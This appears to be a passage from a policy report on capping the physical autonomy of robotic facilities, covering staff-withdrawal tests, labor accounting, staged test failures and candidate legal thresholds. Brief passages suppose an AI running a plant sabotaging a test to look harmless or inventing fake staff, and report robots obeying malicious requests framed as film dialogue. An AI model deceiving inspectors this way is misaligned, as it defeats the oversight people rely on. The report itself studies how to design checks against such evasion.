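Companies will find methods that the drafter didn't foresee. The law could let a regulator disregard any arrangement whose main purpose was to make a facility look more dependent than it was. This would cover the key and the sale of the robot without naming either, but it would give officials a lot of power. In Stanford CIS's *Now your Tesla can come pick you up*, Smith says much already depends on how a government feels about a technology and the company behind it. A regulator who dislikes them "can find language they could use to shut this down".

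An honest firm might have an ordinary reason for hiring a contractor or not automating a job, but it couldn't be sure an official would believe that reason. The law could let owners ask for a binding decision on a facility's classification before they build. The regulator would have to answer quickly, and the decision should lapse if the owner left out a relevant fact or later changed the machines.

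## Testing whether a facility depends on people

Before giving an owner a binding decision, a regulator would need evidence of how long the facility could run without people. The regulator could approve machines before sale, compare a site's records of human work, or run a staff-withdrawal test, in which people leave and inspectors record what fails and when. All three methods are better at proving that a facility can run alone than that it can't. This makes a cap on autonomy harder to enforce, because the owner benefits if the facility seems to depend on people.

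### UN approval for self-driving cars

The newest rules for type approval cover cars that drive themselves at SAE level 3 or above. A UN forum adopted them on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum voted on identical rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a carmaker that gets approval in one member country can sell the car in the others without further checks. The 1998 treaty, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such arrangement. Each country has to go through its own process before the rules apply there, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

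The binding version is not yet in force. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave members of the 1958 treaty six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force in late January 2027 at the earliest.

Under the new rules, a carmaker needs an audited safety management system (UN News, 2026), which is a set of procedures covering the driving system's whole life. The carmaker also writes a safety case, which makes claims about the system and supports them with arguments and evidence. For example, the carmaker might claim that the car yields to pedestrians at every kind of crossing in its operational design domain, explain how it listed the kinds of crossing, and attach test results for each. The case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation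 and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and public roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft, says the authority would judge whether the simulations are credible and could ask for demonstrations or more tests. After the cars go on sale, the carmaker has to monitor them and report safety problems. The draft sets no numerical performance thresholds. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

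A plant owner could write a similar file arguing that the plant needs people. The owner might claim that no machine on site can replace the main transformer, and attach the transformer's weight and the robots' lifting limits. But monitoring would be less useful than it is for cars. Crashes may expose a weakness that a carmaker hides, but a plant that could run alone looks just like one that needs people if its owner keeps them working there.

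Even for cars, regulators are still discussing what should happen when human help doesn't arrive. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper from October 2026 that suggests possible requirements for cars when expected remote support doesn't come. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already requires the maker of a fully automated vehicle to describe the outside infrastructure the vehicle needs and the conditions under which it requests help from a remote operator. A law on facilities could require the same information.

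The United States doesn't approve car models for safety before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can test cars later and order recalls. As of May 2026, manufacturers had no federal safety rule on automated driving to certify against, according to Inside Global Tech. The regulator is instead updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 31, 2027.

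Self-certification might be good enough for a claim that an inspector can easily check later, such as the size of a tank. It would work badly for a claim that a plant would stop within 30 days if everyone left, because nobody would find out whether the claim was true unless that happened.

### Approving robots but inspecting plants

Type approval depends on having many copies of nearly the same thing. Under the European Commission's regulation, vehicles belong to one type if they don't differ in essential aspects, such as the design of the driving system. If testing a type costs $5 million and the maker sells 100,000 cars, the test adds $50 to the cost of each car. The owner of a one-of-a-kind chemical plant would have to pay the whole $5 million.

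A plant's survival time also depends on things outside its design, such as how much stock it holds. Two identical plants would get different results if one had a full warehouse and the other an empty one, and both results would change with the next delivery. It therefore makes more sense to approve robots by model and inspect plants individually. An inspector could then use the maintenance abilities recorded when each model was approved to work out what a site's robots could do together.

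Splitting the work this way has drawbacks. Another British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs considers approving a driving system separately from the car it goes into. This would avoid repeated assessments, but suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could be unclear. Similarly, a robot maker and a plant owner could blame each other if a robot proved capable of more than its certificate stated.

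It may also be impossible to list everything a robot can do. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, an opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School, argues that no factory bench test can predict what an internet-trained model will do when it meets a new object in a messy place. He thinks cars are easier to test because roads have maps, fixed rules and predictable layouts, unlike kitchens or hospital rooms. He and his colleagues found in experiments that robots refused openly malicious commands but obeyed when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film, so a tester who tried only the direct command would have thought the robots were safe.

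Barez's argument is about dangerous behavior, but it also applies to useful skills. A robot that changes a pump in a bench test has shown that it can, but one that fails might still succeed with clearer instructions or a different tool. A bench test therefore gives a minimum for what the robot can do, while setting a cap requires knowing the maximum. Tests should be more reliable in factories than in kitchens because factories are tidier, but a factory would become less tidy after people left and broken parts piled up.

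The contrast with cars may also be weakening. Japan's delegates have raised concerns about driving systems that use a single AI model for the whole task, because it's hard to see how such a model reaches its decisions or to reproduce what it did. Software updates are less likely to invalidate tests of hardware. A robot that can't lift 20 kilograms before an update still won't be able to afterward, unless software was limiting its strength.

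### Records that reveal human work

Once a plant is running, its paperwork shows much of the human labor it uses. Outside organizations hold copies of many of these records:

| Record | What it shows | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Who works there and for how many hours | Tax and pension authorities |
| Door badges | Who was in which building, and when | The security company |
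| Contractor invoices | Repairs by outside firms | The contractors |
| Remote log-ins | Advice or control from a distance | Equipment suppliers and network providers |
| Spare parts | Roughly how many repairs someone or something did | The parts makers |
| Deliveries | What the plant uses up | The trucking companies |

An owner who falsifies one of these records has to make it agree with the others. Nuclear inspectors use the same principle to check whether a country has diverted material that could go into a weapon. For each period, the International Atomic Energy Agency compares what a plant should hold with what it does hold:

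material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 kilograms left. If inspectors find 512, then 8 kilograms are missing, the threshold at which the agency no longer rules out a bomb. The inspectors can also compare the plant's receipts with the sender's shipping records, so hiding a theft by understating the receipts would require the sender's help.

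An inspector could do a similar calculation for labor. Suppose the owner of a chemical plant claims that technicians do all the repairs. The storeroom had 200 pump motors at the start of the quarter, received 90 more and has 170 left, so 120 have gone. If fitting a motor takes four hours, people or machines did 480 hours of work. But the door records show that technicians spent only 130 hours in the pump hall.

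The missing 350 hours don't prove that robots did the work, because a contractor might have come in without a badge or a thief might have sold the motors. The inspector would look for contractors' invoices, robot activity logs and a scrap dealer's receipts for the old motors. A small gap would be weak evidence because repair times vary. Nuclear accounting has the same weakness. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, so inspectors also use cameras and seals.

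Inspectors should also meet some of the workers and ask them about their jobs, such as how to change a motor. An AI system that controlled the accounts could invent technicians, pay their wages into real bank accounts and file their tax forms, but it would have more trouble finding people who could answer those questions.

Even perfect records only show who does the work now, not what a plant's idle robots could do if those people left.

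### How to run a staff-withdrawal test

The most direct test is to send everyone away. An inspector might proceed like this:

1. Define the boundary. List the buildings, machines and contractors that count as part of the facility.
2. Count the stocks. Measure the raw material, fuel and spare parts, so that the owner can't shorten the test by starting with nearly empty tanks.
3. Cut off remote help and deliveries. Block remote workers' accounts and hold back any delivery that needs people.
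4. Remove the staff. Leave only a small safety crew, who may shut the plant down but may not repair it.
5. Log every failure. Record when it happened, what stopped, and whether the machines fixed it.
6. Stop at a safety limit agreed in advance, such as a maximum reactor temperature.

If inspectors cut every cable in the third step, they might disconnect the plant from an AI system that runs it from a data center elsewhere. The plant would then stop because it had lost its software, even if it could run without people. Inspectors should instead leave connections between machines open and watch them for messages from people.

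The inspectors also can't send home everyone who maintains the electricity grid, so they would have to leave the power on during the test and separately estimate how long the grid would last without them. Microsoft's sealed data center on the seabed comes closest to a completed test of this kind, and it also got its power from shore.

Suppose the solvent plant with the filter-cleaning robot goes through the test. The robot cleans the filter on day 5 and every five days after that. On day 19 a seal starts to leak, and output falls by a fifth because nobody replaces it. On day 31 the plant is still running, so the inspectors end the test. They know that the plant can last more than 30 days while the grid works, so it breaks a 30-day cap.

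If the reactor had reached its temperature limit on day 12, the inspectors would have stopped the plant themselves. They would know only that it could last at least 12 days, because it might have recovered or kept running at a dangerous temperature. For a plant that makes something explosive or toxic, the limit would have to be low, and the test might end too early to be useful. The inspectors could fill the pipes of such a plant with water, or test the reactor, the filters and the power supply separately and use the shortest time as the result.

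Inspectors could test rare repairs without waiting years by causing faults on purpose. They might fit a worn seal, jam a conveyor or blow a fuse, and see whether the machines could repair the fault. Each fault would have to be safe to leave unrepaired, since no person would fix it during the test.

### Strikes, lockdowns and evacuations

People sometimes leave large facilities without a regulator asking them to, or owners go to great lengths to make sure that the essential ones stay. These events cost the regulator nothing and can last longer than any inspector could demand:

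| Event | How long | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ulster Workers' Council strike, Northern Ireland, 1974 | 14 days | Power station workers cut the electricity supply, and officials judged that soldiers couldn't run the stations alone |
| Covid lockdown, New York, 2020 | Weeks | The state's grid operator had control-room staff live on site |
| Lockout at ExxonMobil's refinery in Beaumont, Texas, 2021–22 | 10 months | The refinery kept running without about 650 union workers, using managers and temporary staff |
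| Hurricane Ida, US Gulf of Mexico, 2021 | Days to weeks | Companies evacuated platforms and shut off more than 95% of oil production |

None of these cases shows how long a facility could run with nobody there. At Beaumont, the owner replaced the missing workers. In the Gulf, companies deliberately stopped oil production, and storm damage kept some of it offline afterward. In New York, the staff never left.

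These cases show which people owners found hard to replace. Beaumont could do without hundreds of experienced workers, at least for ten months, while the power stations in Northern Ireland depended on staff whose knowledge the army didn't have. The New York operator housed its control-room staff on site, which shows it thought it couldn't lose them.

Strikes also give a regulator enforcing a cap evidence that owners have less reason to fake. An owner gains if the plant stops during a regulator's test, because the plant then appears to depend on people. During a strike, a stopped plant costs the owner money and strengthens the union's position, so the owner usually tries to keep it running. Some owners might still let a plant stop to protect its classification, but that would be expensive. A law could require a report after every strike, evacuation or lockdown, listing who was missing, what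 stopped, and who or what did the missing people's work.

### When the owner wants to fail

An owner facing a cap on physical autonomy wants the plant to stop during the test, whereas most official tests check something the owner wants to prove, such as that a car has good brakes. The owner can easily make the plant stop by loosening a valve, giving a robot an old map, or setting the control software to shut down after three days without staff. In the last case, inspectors would record a survival time of three days even if the plant could otherwise run for longer.

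Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of machines that behaved differently during a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in nearly half a million cars that recognized official emissions tests. The software detected a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

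Cheating to fail this test would be easier for a plant owner than cheating to pass emissions tests was for Volkswagen. Volkswagen's software had to infer when a test was under way, but the owner would know as soon as the inspectors sent everyone home. Volkswagen's engineers also had to make the cars cleaner during the test, while the owner would only have to make something break. If an AI ran the plant, it might cause the failure without the owner's knowledge to make the plant seem harmless.

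Fishing boats are a closer match. The European Union uses engine power to limit how much they can fish, so their owners gain by understating it. Inspectors who measured engines on 68 boats in 14 countries found more power than the certificate stated in 51% of their checks, according to Agence Europe's *An external Commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels*. The Irish boating magazine Afloat reports that specialist inspectors chose the boats, so that figure may not apply to the whole fleet.

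The campaign group Oceana (2025) studied 50 Spanish boats and concluded that 94% appeared to have fraudulent engines. It describes altered data sheets and tampering with the devices that limit power. The boats were certified for a total of 14,393 horsepower but actually had 32,980, according to Oceanographic's *Engine fraud is undermining Spanish sustainable fishing efforts*. Oceana wants stricter controls and its sample is small, but the gap is too large to be explained by careless measurement. Journalismfund Europe notes that official registers list only the certified power, so a regulator who relies on them won't notice the excess power.

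One response is to monitor a boat's engine power continuously, using equipment covered by the European Commission's *Technical specifications and guidance for the implementation of devices* (2025). This should catch many owners who hide engine power, because they gain from it only by using it. Continuously monitoring a plant would catch robots that secretly did repairs, but would miss robots that could do repairs but had never done any.

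### Making a staged failure harder

A team at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment and measuring far more pollution than the official laboratory tests had found. An inspector could similarly arrive at a plant without warning, copy the control software, measure the tanks and start the test that day. This would stop the owner from draining a tank or moving robots off the site, but someone could still send a hidden command in a second.

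The plant's ordinary records can help to expose such a command. Suppose the plant has run unattended for 50 weekends of 60 hours each without stopping. By the 3/*n* rule, inspectors can be 95% confident that it stops by chance less than once every 1,000 hours. The probability that it stops by chance on the first day of a test is then at most about 2.4%. If it did stop that day, the owner would have to explain what was different, and might have a good explanation, such as a delivery that always came on Sunday nights.

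Inspectors should also test robots that the owner isn't using. They could pick a few at random, install the manufacturer's maintenance software and have the robots fit a motor. They could also have a person steer a robot remotely, to test its hands separately from its software. The owner could sabotage the robots in advance, so inspectors should repeat any failed test with a robot of the same model from another site. A regulator enforcing a cap can generally trust a success much more than a failure, because an owner has no reason to fake a successful repair and can't easily do so while inspectors watch.

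Employees could expose tricks that no test would catch, but many would have good reasons to keep quiet. A technician whose only real job is to turn a key every morning would probably lose that job by reporting the trick, so the law would need to offer a reward as well as protection from dismissal. In 2021, the US road safety regulator paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported safety problems at Hyundai and Kia. People who work for robot makers, contractors or competitors might also know what a plant's robots can do, and would risk less by reporting it.

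The law could also put the burden of proof on the owner, so that a large automated plant would count as self-sufficient unless the owner showed otherwise. Volkswagen's case suggests this can work. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted what it had done only after regulators said they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

A staged failure alone can't meet that burden. The owner should have to name each thing that would stop the plant and give evidence that inspectors can check without relying on the plant's behavior. A small raw-material tank is good evidence if nothing could refill it without people. A statement that the robots can't change a pump is much weaker, because even if inspectors find no robot that could do it today, nobody can prove that next month's software won't make it possible.

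An owner whose plant depended mainly on its technicians' skill might therefore be unable to prove this, and would then have to reduce the plant's stocks or add some other physical limit. That seems fair to ask of a large chemical works or data center. Small businesses should be exempt, because a bakery with two humanoids, for example, can't afford an engineer's report on them.

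## Candidate legal lines applied to four facilities

Once a regulator can test a facility, the law still has to say which results trigger a restriction. The four lines below are illustrations, and none comes from a real bill:

1. Presence line: "This Act applies to a facility that operates for more than 7 consecutive days with no individual on site."
2. Labor line: "This Act applies to a facility that uses fewer than 500 hours of human labor, including the labor of contractors and remote staff, for each $1 million of output."
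3. Survival line: "This Act applies to a facility that could continue to operate for more than 30 days after all human labor, on site and remote, and all deliveries that need people had stopped."
4. Joint-control line: "This Act applies to any person who controls, alone or with affiliated companies, robots able to make robots of the same kind, together with enough electricity and computing power to run them."

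Suppose a regulator applies them to four facilities, with invented figures and 2,000 working hours a year for each full-time employee:

- A machining plant runs for ten days with nobody inside. A crew of 40 then spends four ten-hour days restocking it, changing worn tools and repairing the machines. Its output is worth $100 million a year.
- An AI data center employs 500 people, has staff on site at all hours and sells $5 billion of computing a year. Without people, the grid would last a week, and the generators have fuel for two more days.
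- A mine with driverless trucks employs 800 people and sells 20 million tonnes of ore a year at $100 a tonne. The trucks run out of fuel within a day if nobody refuels them.
- A fleet of 200 humanoids assembles ten more humanoids a day, which sell for $30,000 each. The robots repair each other and run on the owner's solar panels, batteries and servers. Sixty people unload parts, test the finished robots and ship them. The storeroom holds parts for 200 robots.

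| Facility | Presence line | Labor line | Survival line | Joint-control line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machining plant | Yes, empty for 10 days | Yes, 416 hours | No, 10 days | No, makes only parts |
| AI data center | No, never empty | Yes, 200 hours | No, 9 days | No, has no robots |
| Driverless mine | No, never empty | No, 800 hours | No, 1 day | No, trucks can't make trucks |
| Humanoid fleet | No, staffed daily | No, about 1,100 hours | No, 20 days | Yes |

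Of the four facilities, the humanoid fleet is the closest to what worries Cotra, but three of the candidate lines don't restrict it. Two of the lines restrict the machining plant, even though it can't last two weeks without its crew.

### Where the lines go wrong

Which plants the presence line covers depends heavily on the number of days chosen. Seisanzai Japan's *Next-generation smart factory with 30% increase in MC production capacity* (2019) reports that a machine-tool plant called DS3 can run unmanned for up to 72 hours. Industrial Automation India repeats the 30-day figure for FANUC, but adds that people are still essential for maintenance, programming and supervision. FANUC would therefore cross a seven-day line and DS3 would not, although both need people. A plant could also avoid the line by keeping one guard on site. Time's *Brave new world at the factory* describes a Yamazaki plant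 in Nagoya running at full speed at midnight with only a night watchman inside.

Prices affect which facilities cross the labor line. If ore rose from $100 to $170 a tonne, the mine's figure would fall from 800 hours to about 470, and the mine would cross the line even though the same people were doing the same work. The data center crosses it because computing is expensive, while the humanoid fleet does not because its robots are cheap. A drafter could count hours per tonne or per robot instead, but then every industry would need its own threshold.

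The survival line correctly classifies the machining plant and the mine. It fails to cover the humanoid fleet because the fleet has enough parts to build only 200 robots, and building ten a day would use them up in 20 days. By then the fleet would have doubled, because nobody would be there to ship the new robots away. Like the lunar factory, the fleet could last much longer if it stopped building and used the parts only for repairs. If a fifth of each robot's parts wore out every year, the stored parts would last the original 200 robots five years.

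A drafter could fix this by counting operation at any speed, but the machining plant would cross the line too. Its metal and cutting tools would last 100 days at a tenth of its normal pace if nothing broke. A narrower version would count slow operation only where the machines also do their own repairs, which would cover the humanoids but not the machining plant.

The joint-control line restricts the humanoid fleet without requiring an estimate of how long the fleet would last. But it would also restrict a university laboratory with a solar panel, a desktop computer and three robot arms that can bolt together a fourth. A minimum of 100 robots would exempt the laboratory. The humanoids' owner could try to avoid the restriction by renting computing from a cloud company, so the law would have to treat rented computing as under the renter's control. If the law also treated grid electricity this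 way, it would cover nearly every factory where robots make robots, including FANUC's.

The joint-control line doesn't depend on who makes the motors and chips, so meeting it doesn't show that a fleet is self-sufficient. It seems more useful for deciding which owners must report to a regulator. The survival line, with the narrower wording, is the better basis for a restriction.

### Tiers instead of a single line

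A law could also have several levels, with stricter duties at each one. Anthony Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, proposes such a scheme for AI systems. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the worst risks come from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, so his tiers count how many of these a system has to a strong degree:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
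|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, a non-removable off switch and other controls |
| RT-4 | Any model above a computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

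The RT-4 limit is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use, and the prohibition would last until countries agreed to lift it.

A system has strong autonomy if it can do many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The last condition would cover a robot that needs only a software update to qualify. Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks the system wasn't trained for, and strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. Aguirre counts robots and self-driving cars as autonomous but considers the cars narrow. The mine's trucks would therefore be in RT-1, or in RT-2 if they drove as well as an expert. The humanoids could reach RT-3 if one general model ran them.

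These tiers measure freedom from oversight rather than from labor, so the data center's tier would depend on the models it ran, whether it had 500 technicians or none. Aguirre's scheme is therefore a poor substitute for the survival line, but his distinction between prohibited and managed activities is useful. He wants prohibited activities defined as precisely as possible, but accepts gray areas in activities that governments only manage, provided the institutions managing them are strong. For facilities, this suggests one sharp limit at the top and looser tiers below it.

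A newer proposal, Autonomous Robotics Compliance, grades permission to use a robot. Eide and Holt (2026) describe it in *ARC*, a preprint from the company Wybe Labs that has not been peer reviewed. The levels run from A0, where a person controls the robot remotely, to A5, "open autonomy". No robot can qualify for A5, because Eide and Holt think that no available evidence could justify operation without supervision or limits.

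Each permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. A robot might have A4 permission in a warehouse and A2 in a care home. A robot that keeps learning on site can't go above A3, and one that keeps learning from the rest of its fleet can't normally go above A2. If a robot stops meeting the conditions of its permission, the permission is suspended and drops one level automatically.

In Eide and Holt's example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home needs at least 400 supervised hours and no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours to earn A3 permission. It must also follow the required steps in at least 98% of the cases where something goes wrong, and have no unresolved serious incident. However, 400 hours is too short to establish that the robot meets the intervention limit. By the 3/*n* rule, 400 hours without an intervention would show with 95% confidence only that the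 rate was below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Showing 0.25 would take 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated their thresholds.

Licensing robots one at a time would also miss the humanoid fleet. The 200 robots could repair each other and build more robots with only an A3 or A4 permission each, and none would need A5.

The automatic drop is worth borrowing, because an owner who stopped filing reports couldn't keep a license by waiting for the regulator to act. But it would work more slowly on a factory. A care home can start supervising a meal robot more closely the same afternoon, while a plant that had dismissed its mechanics might need months to hire and train new ones, so its quickest way to comply might be to remove spare parts from the site.

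### French companies with 49 employees

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. In France, a company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with its own budget, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records to show that unusually many companies report just under 50 employees. About 12% of firms had exactly 49 employees two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

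They calculate that the rules are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. The loss to the economy would be 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size‐dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*, studied the same threshold but treated the rules as a one-time cost followed by a small payroll tax. They estimate that abolishing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap shows how much the estimated cost depends on the model.

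Many of the companies may have been larger than they reported. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) rebuilt each company's headcount from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that under-reported their workforce rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. The share that had a works council, or were trying to elect one, jumped from around 25% to 60% when reported headcount passed 49.

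Companies risked little by reporting the false figure. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) explains that the headcount the labor code requires was hard to calculate and companies didn't have to declare it. The number in the tax return was usually the only public one, and nobody imposed substantial penalties for getting it wrong. The paper concludes that the rules may cost less than earlier studies found, because those studies assumed that companies obeyed the rules.

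Garicano and colleagues doubted that cheating could explain much. They pointed out that France had about one inspector for every 100 companies with ten or more employees, and that investment and hours per worker both rose just below the threshold, as if companies were really avoiding new hires. But a company that underreports its workers would also appear to have more investment and hours per worker if the calculation used its reported headcount. The payroll evidence seems stronger, because honest mistakes wouldn't become more common exactly where underreporting starts to benefit the company.

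### What clustering means for a cap on autonomy

Clustering just below the limit would not necessarily be a problem for a survival cap. France didn't pass its labor laws to keep companies small, so a company that stops growing at 49 employees is an unwanted side effect. But a government that caps survival time at 30 days wants facilities to stay below 30 days, so the law would be having its intended effect if a hundred plants really could last only 29 days.

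The French experience is more worrying if owners report their facilities' survival times themselves. Many would report 29 days whatever the true figure was, and a regulator who saw reports cluster at that figure couldn't tell compliant owners from dishonest ones. To check the reports, the regulator would need an independent record comparable to the French payroll data, such as suppliers' delivery records.

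Duties that rise gradually with survival time would reduce the temptation to under-report it. Suppose owners paid $200,000 a year once survival time exceeded 30 days. An owner at 31 days could save all of it by hiding one day. If owners instead paid $10,000 a year for each day above ten, hiding one day would save only $10,000. But a rich owner could pay the fee and keep increasing survival time until the facility needed nobody, so the law would still need a hard limit as well.

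The French data also give some support for treating an owner's related sites as one facility. Garicano and colleagues note that a company could split into subsidiaries to stay under 50 employees. They found a sharp break at the threshold even among independent companies, so splitting can't explain the whole pattern. The break was weaker when they counted each corporate group as one company, which could mean that some groups had split.

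An owner with 90 robots at each of three sites has 270 in total, well above a minimum of 100. Survival times can't be added this way, so three similar plants that can each last 29 days won't last 87 days together. But a site with repair robots and no parts, and another with parts and no robots, could last far longer together than either could alone.

### Objections to drawing any line

Opponents of a cap can point to lost output. To escape the labor line, the machining plant would have to use 50,000 hours of labor a year instead of 41,600, by paying about four more people who would have nothing useful to do. That is a small cost for a $100 million plant, but it would grow if robots became much cheaper than people and the law kept companies from using them. If Binder is right that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, a strict cap could prevent an enormous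 amount of growth. Some supporters would answer that they want to slow this growth.

The machining plant and the university laboratory show how easily a legal line can restrict facilities that pose little danger. Raising the threshold would exempt some such facilities but would also miss more of the dangerous facilities.

Definitions also go out of date. *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), argues that ISO's vocabulary gives so little guidance on grading autonomy that legislators use a robot's shape as a proxy. New shapes will appear, so many such bills will soon be obsolete. FAI's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) proposes classifying a robot's body and its level of autonomy separately, since most types of body can have most levels of autonomy. The objection that definitions go out of date is strong against the FCC's definition, which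 depends on how a robot moves and what it weighs, and weaker against the survival line, which doesn't mention robots.

Numerical limits can become outdated, just as wording can. Inflation would raise the dollar value of every plant's output, so more plants would cross the labor line each year. Aguirre concedes a similar problem with his computing limits. As chips improve, the limits would apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and better algorithms might make the limits too high.

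A national law also has little force abroad. Aguirre accepts that companies can generally get around a local ban by moving, and he wants countries to agree on the most important prohibitions. He thinks computing limits are enforceable because only a few companies make the necessary chips. Those companies could help enforce a cap on robot factories only while the factories still bought chips from them. Without an international agreement, a country that adopted a strict cap might lose its factories and still face the danger from factories elsewhere.

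### Reporting before prohibition

Supporters can reply that the law doesn't have to begin with a ban. Aguirre would phase in his computing rules, starting with quarterly good-faith estimates and ending with figures that chips certify cryptographically. He would also use liability while regulators wrote detailed rules. Developers of systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm, even without fault. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could keep the ordinary, more lenient standard.

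The owner of a large automated site could start by reporting the site's stocks, the jobs that people still do there and an estimate of its survival time. If the machining plant were misclassified, it would then have to do some extra paperwork but could stay in business. The regulator would also learn how facilities compare before choosing a limit. A 30-day cap would cost companies almost nothing at first if no site could last more than ten days, but if hundreds could already last longer than 30, legislators would know how many companies the cap would disrupt.

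This answers the objection about false positives well, and the one about lost output at least for a few years. It does little to answer the objection about other countries. It also depends on companies reporting honestly, and the French tax returns show that they may misreport when nobody checks.

Delay is the greater danger. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. If companies race to automate as Cotra expects, a legislature that waited for a worrying report before drafting a cap could finish too late. It could instead pass the cap along with the reporting duty and have the cap take effect only when inspectors found a site that could last more than 20 days, but owners would then have a reason to hide the first such site. A fixed starting date would be harder to manipulate, but legislators would have to choose it before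 they had seen any reports.
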